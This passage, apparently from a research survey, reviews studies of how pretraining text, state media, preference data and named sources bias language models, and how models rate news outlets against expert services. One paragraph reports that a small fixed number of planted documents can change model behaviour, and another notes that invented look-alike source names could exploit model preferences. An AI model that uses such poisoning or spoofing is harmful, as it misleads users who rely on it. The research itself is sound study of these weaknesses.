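Here P₁ is the probability before tuning, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = β × log(P₂(answer) / P₁(answer)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so doesn't affect the ranking. The logarithm is the same quantity as the score s in DPO. The formula works for almost any two models, even if neither came from the other. If we set P₁ to Gemma's probabilities and P₂ to Llama's, r is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

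The raw ratio has a practical flaw, which is that it can be enormous for answers that neither model would ever give. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½ × (P₁ + P₂) × (log P₂ − log P₁)

Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 0.1 in one model and 0.4 in the other. The difference in logs is 1.39 and the score is 0.35. A meaningless fragment whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a larger difference in logs, 9.2, but its score is practically zero.

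"Freedom" scored highest in the comparison among the roughly 85,500 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, then narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to mitigate it.

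Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma versions after training on 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, and it may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

A plausible reason for this persistence is that few preference pairs concern whether love is better than freedom. Training changes the scores where the annotators' choices require it, and elsewhere the model may keep much of its initial ranking.

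One-word answers to strange questions are very unlike ordinary use, though earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers. The experiments also trace the difference to the base model but don't show which documents caused it. Llama and Gemma differ in design and vocabulary as well as in training data. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so the gap means that the models lean differently, and there is no neutral point from which to measure either one.

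### Resemblance without training

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) also suspect that pretraining causes a bias, but they did not train any models. They had four small Llama and Qwen models label posts and comments from four datasets on hate speech, violence and similar problems. They called a model's label a ghost prediction if none of the item's human annotators had chosen it. They built a statistical profile of each model, called the Ghost Annotator, from its ghost predictions and measured which human annotators had similar profiles.

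Only one dataset had enough annotators from different backgrounds to compare groups. The largest group was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With profiles built from the other three datasets, about 21% to 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators closest to the ghost, the lowest share of the ten groups. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, at 28% to 29%. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group won't be enough to bring models closer to that group.

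This is much weaker evidence than a training experiment. The models had not been tuned on these annotators' labels, so the size of the group could not have influenced them. The shortfall is also small. About 36 of the 169 men were in the closest quarter, where an even spread would put 42, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. With profiles built from the same dataset as the annotators, the men's share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model.

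The meaning of closeness to the ghost is also unclear. The profile comes from cases where the model disagreed with every annotator, and the paper at one point describes it as a way to identify the moderators a model resembles least. Lai and colleagues attribute the four models' nearly identical results to a shared bias in pretraining data, but a profile of only three numbers might produce similar results for almost any model.

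### Partisan and state-controlled text

A better test of pretraining data is to add text of a known kind and measure how the model changes. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and similarly grouped Reddit forums. They removed potentially hateful posts and measured each model's politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

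The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the largest shift highlighted, RoBERTa moved from 2.97 on the social scale, which is fairly conservative, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 after training on news.

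Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the detectors differed in how they handled hate speech against particular groups and false claims from particular partisan sources. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed these differences.

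Both models are tiny by today's standards. A recent experiment used a larger model and better controls. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied news articles that China's government had scripted and newspapers had then published. They continued the training of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on one of three kinds of text:

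- scripted news
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding copies of state-coordinated text

Each version then received the same tuning in English. The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. A result of 50% would mean no change. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect, and ordinary web pages had the weakest.

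The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both said yes. The model trained on other state-controlled news said no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in languages that share characters with Chinese, especially Japanese, and to some extent in English.

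The second set of articles covered similar events, so the subject alone can't explain the stronger effect of scripted news. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, where they would be scattered among billions of other pages. In the experiment they came last in training, and models tend to retain recent material better than older material. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how closely it matches commercial training.

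They therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. In a blind comparison, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to a question about China more favourable when the question was asked in Chinese rather than English 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. The team also tested four commercial models in the languages of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more pro-government the models' answers were in its language relative to English. These comparisons are correlational, and ordinary citizens' writing may also be more favourable to the government in some languages. The team repeated the audits with newer models for its companion website and found the same general pattern.

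State-scripted text can be hard to find. In one public corpus, 1.64% of the Chinese pages closely matched state-coordinated articles, but only 12% of those pages came from a known government or news site. An audit that matches websites to ratings of outlets would miss most of the copies. Waight and colleagues expect such text to have the most influence in languages that have little text online and belong mostly to one country. One example is Uyghur, the language in which Li and colleagues found the highest share of state media.

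After propaganda is removed, training data still lacks the opinions that censorship has kept off the web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They point out that Russian law also suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so even text by ordinary Russians is disproportionately likely to match the official position. They therefore filter Russian text by topic as well as by website.

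### Planted documents and machine-written text

Someone could plant documents to influence chatbots, though Chinese newspapers did not publish scripted articles for that purpose. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small and roughly fixed number of planted documents could change the behaviour of models of quite different sizes. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, but this did not prevent the effect, so a tiny share of a corpus is not necessarily harmless.

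The experiment tested a narrow behaviour that the models would otherwise never have shown. Changing a model's view of a well-known subject is probably harder, because the planted pages would have to compete with many others. They would face less competition in a data void, where few reliable pages exist.

Text written by other models can harm a model trained on it, even if no one intends it to. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality declined and rare content disappeared first. To see why, suppose 1% of pages express a minority view, and each new model learns from 100 pages written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 pages contains the view, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it.

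The main reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the decline largely stops if each model trains on the original human text plus all the machine-written text so far. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a new batch of data, and each batch adds a random error with variance v. If every generation uses only the latest batch, the errors accumulate, and after n generations the variance is n × v. If every generation uses all the batches, the nth error counts only 1/n as much, and the total is

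v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 × v, however many generations follow.

This second case is closer to how developers build a corpus, since web archives still contain pages from before ChatGPT. But old pages don't cover recent events, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages now contain machine-written or machine-edited passages. The calculation also covers only random errors. If every model has the same bias on a question, each model's output adds to that bias, and the original text can only dilute it.

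### Pretraining and preference data compared

Pretraining can influence a tuned model through both P₁ and r in the formula for tuning with a reward. P₁ comes from the base model, and Christian and colleagues show that the reward r can partly come from a base model too. Suppose a base model is four times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom". A reward model that scored the two equally would leave the odds at 4 to 1. If the reward model inherited the same bias toward "Love" and its scores doubled the odds, they would become 8 to 1, even if no annotator had compared the two words.

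Preference data have a large effect for their size. Ali and colleagues used a few thousand ratings to reduce toxicity by 0.242 on a scale of 0 to 1. This may be partly because preference tuning comes at the end of training. The experiment by Waight and colleagues also resembled late tuning more than pretraining from scratch, which probably increased the effect of its 6,400 scripted articles. Neither result shows how much a document influences a model when it appears early in training, among trillions of other words.

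Raters' leanings may mainly affect the quality a model is tuned on, while pretraining continues to determine much of the rest. The gaps between models tuned on different groups' ratings appeared only in the quality whose ratings were used for tuning, and the lean towards love or freedom survived tuning on tens of thousands of preference pairs that probably had little to do with either. Christian and colleagues similarly consider preference tuning effective for style, tone and avoiding harmful content, but much less so for underlying values. If this is right, developers can't rely on tuning a model only on helpfulness ratings to correct a political slant it picked up from the corpus.

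The effect sizes don't show which route matters more, because the experiments measured different things. A 0.035 difference in toxicity can't be compared with a change in the rank of "Freedom". A direct comparison would need at least two pretraining corpora and two groups of raters, with a model trained on each of the four combinations and all four models answering the same questions. None of these studies did that. Pretraining even a mid-sized model twice is expensive, while hiring a second group of raters costs far less. This may be one reason why the evidence on raters comes from experiments that changed the raters, while much of the evidence on pretraining comes from models that someone else had already trained.

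## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting sources

A trained model often has to answer from documents that disagree. For example, a web search on whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer returns pages on both sides, and the model's answer depends on which pages it follows. Researchers test how much the source matters by keeping the text the same and changing only the named source.

### Relevance before credibility

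In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) left out source names and looked at signs of credibility in the text itself. They collected yes-or-no questions on which real web pages disagree. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and told it to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave that passage's answer.

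The researchers then edited the passages. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, to account for the effect of making any edit. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although such a line contains no evidence and any website owner could add one. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people look for when they judge a page, mostly made no difference or lowered the win rate.

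The models included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, both long out of date. The passages also didn't include a web address or publisher, so the study can't show how a model treats a familiar source.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources so that a model could not already know that a real outlet was right about a real event. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a nationality or a budget, to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

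The team tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received two tables, a question and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer and calculated

preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Suppose two tables give different nationalities for a woman called Sarah Kim. Without sources, the model gives table A's answer a probability of 60%, perhaps only because table A comes first. When table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, the probability rises to 75%. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 15 percentage points, which excludes any preference it already had for table A's answer. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

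All 13 models favoured a table with any type of source over one marked as having no source. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

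These preferences only partly match the same models' answers to direct questions about which source is more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the direct answer was the opposite of the model's behaviour.

The two tables were equally plausible, so it would have been reasonable not to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even when no sources were named. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 models, so it doesn't depend on forcing the models to choose.

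### Saying it twice

The ranking was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a contradictory claim from social media, and varied both how many users made the claim and how often its table appeared. The figures below show the average change in preference, in percentage points, compared with one user and one table:

| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
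| One social media user | (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two social media users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

In both cases where the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media version. Based on these averages, a second user adds roughly 4 to 6 points, and a second copy of the text adds 28 to 30.

Sound reasoning would do the reverse, because an independent second report is new evidence and a copy is not.

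The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This strengthened the original preferences, but in most cases not enough to restore the ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The team made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and trained it to give the same answers with repetition as the original model gave without it. The training minimises

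0.2 × D(original, no repetition; copy, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, no repetition; copy, repetition)

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to A and B and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

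The training data covered only newspapers and individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Before fine-tuning, repeating a table that had no source shifted the model's preference between it and an agency's table by 45.9 points. After fine-tuning, and with a prompt to consider credibility, the shift was 9.6 points, a reduction of 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the repeated information came from social media posts, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

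The method preserves whatever ranking a model starts with, sensible or not. Schuster and colleagues also point out that deleting the duplicate table would have worked in a test this simple. Copies on the web are harder to recognise, and it isn't known whether the training would work on them.

### Outlets with real reputations

Real outlets have reputations that a model can pick up in training. For Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, the question was which outlets a model cites when it answers questions about the news. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles from 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event. Five models answered a question about each event and cited the articles they used. The researchers measured the slant of the citations as

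100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

A score of 10 means 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. The scores ranged from 5.0 for a small Qwen model to 10.6 for a larger Qwen model, with GPT-4o at 9.2. Conventional search programs, which rank documents by how well they match the question, scored between −2.8 and 1.6 on the same articles.

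Removing the outlets' names eliminated most of the models' lean. Swapping the names between the two articles almost completely reversed it, so the models were responding mainly to the names rather than the text. GPT-4o identified an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but an article's leaning from its text only 63.6% of the time, not far above chance.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar result with 12 models and 3,855 news events. Each time, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose articles with a right-leaning perspective more often when these were attributed to those outlets. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

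Instructions to be fair did not help in either study. When Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, the lean to the left grew in nearly all cases. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the preference. Specific instructions worked better. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price when choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%.

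Khan and colleagues also presented equivalent content under the names of different journals and shops. Some of the models' preferences look sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the paper was about medicine, but in only 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

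Other preferences are harder to defend. Some models treated "K years old" differently from "established in year Y", although the two give the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on the social network X. The researchers warn that someone could exploit such gaps by inventing a name that resembles a trusted one.

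The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public training corpora. The counts did not explain the ranking, since Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Later training affects the preferences, because two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different ones.

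### The author's nationality

A source can also be a person described by a single fact, such as nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the US, or to a language model.

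When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Naming a person from China as the author lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

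Scores may fall because a statement doesn't match what would be expected from its source. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American, because the proposal did not fit the American system.

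Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that hostility to Chinese people is the cause. They suggest that the models infer what someone from a given country would think and agree less with a statement that doesn't match. The differences between topics fit this explanation. On the war in Gaza, for example, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese author than with anonymous ones. But the explanation rests on a few individual examples, and training that rewards a model for caution on political subjects could produce the same pattern.

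### Newer models and live search

Most of these experiments gave small or older models two or three prepared documents. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It tested 12 models as agents that searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but none of the most powerful models now available.

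Live results differ in quality, so a model could choose one website more often because it has better offers. The researchers had an AI judge check which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing source names. They compared only results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

Every model still preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and these preferences were mostly the same across models. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service.

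To measure how much an agent's site preferences hurt users, Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so only 2% of the time. Between two sites with no clear preference either way, it chose the worse result 19% of the time.

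In those comparisons, the preferred sites' results may have been better in ways the judge missed, so the researchers took pairs of equally suitable results and swapped only the site names and addresses. Every model selected the same product more often under a preferred site's name, by between 19 and 65 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. The effect therefore isn't limited to old models or invented documents.

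Song and colleagues also showed how training could create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using fictional shops. When one shop's name appeared with the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it appeared with the better product half the time, the models showed no preference. The same balanced training removed an existing preference for Amazon. Every training label was correct, so accurate labels alone don't prevent a model from learning to use the source as a shortcut.

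Forced choices also prevent models from reporting both sides of a disputed question, which a good answer may do. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) let models write full answers to 100 of the disputed questions that Wan and colleagues had collected. They split each answer into claims and checked every claim against every document. For GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B, between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by one document and contradicted by another. A claim that acknowledged the disagreement would not have counted toward these figures. Asking the models for balance changed the figures by less than two percentage points.

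### A taste for machine-written text

Models may also favour text by other models, even when nobody tells them who wrote it. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, using the products' details. These two models and others then chose between two offers of the same product, one with the original description and one with the new one.

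Seven of the eight models chose the product with GPT-4's description between 83% and 95% of the time, and the smallest model chose it about half the time. Human research assistants, who could also answer that they had no preference, chose it only 28% of the time. The gap between models and humans was much smaller for abstracts of scientific papers. The same seven models chose GPT-4's abstract 70% to 82% of the time, and the humans chose it 60% of the time.

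Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models were biased when choosing products but consider the results for papers inconclusive. A fluent description is weak evidence that a product is good, but an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, so its style may be a fair guide to the paper. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the models could in principle choose products better than people do. The human comparison was also small and relied on assistants instead of real customers.

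Later analysis suggests that models share a preference for model-written text in general, although the paper's subtitle refers to models favouring "their own" content. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published version of the experiment, in which five models each wrote texts and judged all five models' texts against human ones. For products, models chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films, models' own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more, but not a smaller one.

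Models can favour machine-written prose, but labelling it as machine-written seems to lower their ratings of it. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin in which 556 people and a panel of language models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels identifying the human and AI authors. Both people and models rated a text more favourably when it was labelled as human-written. In the study by Germani and Spitale, three of the four models also agreed slightly less with statements attributed to a language model than with anonymous ones, by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

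### Sound inference or prejudice

A model can be right to let the source influence its answer. If one source has been right more often than another, its report deserves more weight under Bayes' rule, and a model that ignored this would make more errors. Dai and colleagues warn against deleting outlets' names because the names help distinguish reputable journalism from unverified or planted pages.

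Whether a particular preference is justified depends first on whether it favours more accurate sources, and these experiments mostly can't show that. The invented agencies and newspapers have no track record to check, and the ratings that Dai and colleagues used describe outlets' political leaning, not their accuracy. The models' lean to the left could therefore be political favouritism, a side effect of favouring outlets with a better reputation for accuracy, or both.

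In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence that contained the right answer and attributed it to either a reputable source or an anonymous post. The models reported more confidence when the source was reputable, as Bayesian reasoning would suggest, but they did not always answer more accurately.

Some errors are recognisable without knowing which sources are reliable. A model makes such an error when it treats an outlet's age differently from its founding date, or changes its answer because a table appears twice, since neither difference adds any information.

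A source should also matter less once the reader knows the facts they had been inferring from it. Song and colleagues noticed that when listings gave no price, agents justified choosing a preferred shop by assuming it was cheap. When the researchers added the same price to both listings, five models chose the preferred shop less often, but still between 59% and 94% of the time. Part of the remaining preference could be reasonable, since a shop's name may also be evidence about its delivery or returns.

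The ratings of Chinese authors are harder to justify. On a factual question, a claim is often stronger evidence when it goes against what its author would be expected to say. Suppose a neutral witness asserts a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 9. A witness with a motive to deny the claim might assert it only 30% of the time if it is true, but 2% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 15. On a question of values, such as whether Taiwan ought to be recognised as a state, the author's nationality doesn't change the merits of the argument.

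Even a preference that is right on average can be unfair in a particular case. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

Such cases are more serious because so many people use these models. Human readers have different habits, so some will usually try a good but little-known site. If most models avoid the same site, it could lose nearly all the users who rely on models. Song and colleagues warn that the preference could grow stronger if the models' choices become training data.

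## Comparing AI ratings of sources and answers with expert ratings

A model's preference for certain sources may be reasonable if those sources are more accurate. Researchers test models' judgment by asking them to rate websites or grade answers, then comparing the results with experts' ratings. Most comparisons of website ratings use two American services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, as the standard, so the results depend on what those services measure.

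### What the rating services measure

NewsGuard's journalists judge news sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the points for each:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
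| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its authors | 5 |

A site with fewer than 60 points counts as unreliable. An analyst drafts each rating and contacts the site if it seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and both of the company's chief executives then review the draft.

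NewsGuard scores sites on openness as well as accuracy. A site that fails the two most important criteria but passes the other seven gets 60 points, the minimum for "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate site that publishes no corrections and fails all four disclosure criteria gets 62.5. A model's rating can therefore differ from NewsGuard's without being wrong about the site's accuracy.

Media Bias/Fact Check places each outlet on two scales. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, the bias scale runs from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Economic and social positions count for 35% each, and the balance of news reports and of editorials for 15% each. The factual scale runs from 0 (best) to 10. It gives 40% of the weight to failed fact checks, 25% to sourcing, 25% to transparency and 10% to one-sidedness. An outlet that scores 4, 6, 7 and 6 on these gets

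0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.10 × 6 = 5.45

which the service calls "Mixed". Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and five full stories, a small sample for an outlet that publishes daily. The service describes its ratings as structured human judgments and does not claim that they are perfectly objective.

The service also gives each outlet a credibility rating out of 10. It awards up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for closeness to the political centre, and up to 3 for traffic and age. A new, little-read outlet with a "High" factual rating gets 6 points and "High Credibility" if it is centrist, but 4 points and "Medium Credibility" if it is clearly left or right. Researchers who compare models with this rating are therefore using a measure that lowers the scores of left- and right-wing outlets regardless of their accuracy.

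### Agreement, coverage and the charge of slant

Different rating services mostly agree with each other. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including those of both services, found them highly consistent and combined them into one list, which Yang and Menczer (2023) used in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. Given this agreement, one service's ratings are unlikely to be merely eccentric, but raters who share journalistic norms could also share a bias.

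The services cover most of the news that people read but only a tiny part of the web. NewsGuard says it covers the news sites that account for 95% of online engagement, and Media Bias/Fact Check had 9,850 active sources in July 2026, according to its *About This Data*. Yang and Menczer found only 7,523 sites from the combined list among the 5.5 million most popular websites, or about one in 730. When a chatbot cites a company's page or a hobbyist's blog, usually neither service has rated it.

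Conservative critics accuse both services of favouring the left. NewsBusters complained in *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged* (2022) that *USA Today* kept its score of 100 after removing more than 20 articles by a reporter who had fabricated sources. NewsGuard generally replies to such charges that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. Its rules also let a site pass the main accuracy criterion if it generally corrects or retracts major mistakes quickly and openly. This one case can't show whether NewsGuard would have treated a conservative newspaper differently, but it does show that a pass-or-fail score may change little after a serious lapse.

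Media Bias/Fact Check gives low credibility ratings to 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones. Its main explanation is volume: users submit more right-leaning sites, and right-leaning networks have created over a thousand sites that imitate local newspapers. But volume explains only part of the gap. The service classes 4,172 sources as right or right-centre and 3,206 as left or left-centre, so the low ratings come to about 30% of the right-leaning total and 16% of the left-leaning total. (These shares are approximate, because the low-credibility counts also include sources with a very slight lean.)

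The service attributes the rest to the sites' conduct, such as hiding their ownership and making false claims about vaccines, climate change and elections. But stricter treatment of right-leaning sites would produce the same numbers. Reviewers could test for this by rating articles without knowing which outlet published them.

### Rating a website from its address

Yang and Menczer's 2025 version tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Newer models have since replaced all nine. Each model received a site's web address and rated the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it didn't know the site. The models' rank correlation with the expert ratings averaged 0.50. Their correlation with each other was much higher, at 0.79.

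Averaging the nine models' ratings would therefore help very little. By the standard formula for the correlation of an average, it would raise their correlation with the expert ratings from 0.50 to only about 0.55. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they were trained on overlapping data.

Among models from the same developer, the larger ones more often declined to rate a site, especially an obscure one. Smaller models were more likely to invent an answer. Only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. The researchers checked the responses for 200 sites by hand and found that some models rated sites they had failed to identify, and some confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

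To look for political lean, Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating for 2,683 sites whose audiences leaned towards one US party. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly higher relative to the experts than they did right-leaning ones. Copying the experts can't fully explain this lean, because it is measured relative to their ratings, and if those ratings lean left, most of the models lean further left.

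When told that they were Democrats or Republicans, nearly all the models shifted their ratings in favour of that party's outlets. Telling them that they were Independents reduced their political lean and brought their ratings closer to the experts'. Averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about equally well.

### The cues models use

A model given only a web address can judge a site only by what it remembers about it. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), six models instead read the text of 2,286 news homepages and classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable. They recognised 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about a third of them as unreliable. The models were also more likely to misclassify a reliable outlet if it leaned right.

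Some of these errors may be due to the task. A homepage often doesn't show whether an outlet corrects its mistakes or who owns it, and NewsGuard awards points for both.

The models also listed keywords to explain each decision. For reliable outlets they often gave terms like "local news", and for unreliable ones "deep state", "fake news" and the names of Trump and Biden. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models respond to wording and style instead of applying explicit standards. The keywords are weak evidence for this, because a model's explanation may not match what influenced its answer. A better test would be to add or remove such words on an otherwise identical page.

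Testing the models without the homepages gives stronger evidence that reputation matters. On F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 with the homepage and 0.77 without it. The models therefore achieved most of their accuracy without reading the page. An expert would also recognise Reuters by name, but a model that relies on names will be least useful for new or obscure sites, where users most need help.

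Loru and colleagues had 50 ordinary readers in Rome each judge six of 31 Italian news sites after browsing the homepage and up to two articles. The participants rated unreliable sites as reliable about as often as they did reliable sites. A system of AI agents that followed the same steps identified all the unreliable sites but rejected many reliable ones. Both the participants and the agents ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. The agents also put ownership transparency in their top three, as a professional fact-checker might, while the participants paid more attention to language and writing style. The participants were mostly young and had limited time for each site, so they may have done worse than readers who know an outlet well.

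### Experts, voters and lesser-known outlets

Expert ratings and public trust can be very different. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three open models with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and with surveys of voters, for 27 American and 20 German outlets. The table gives the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets:

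| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models (range) | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

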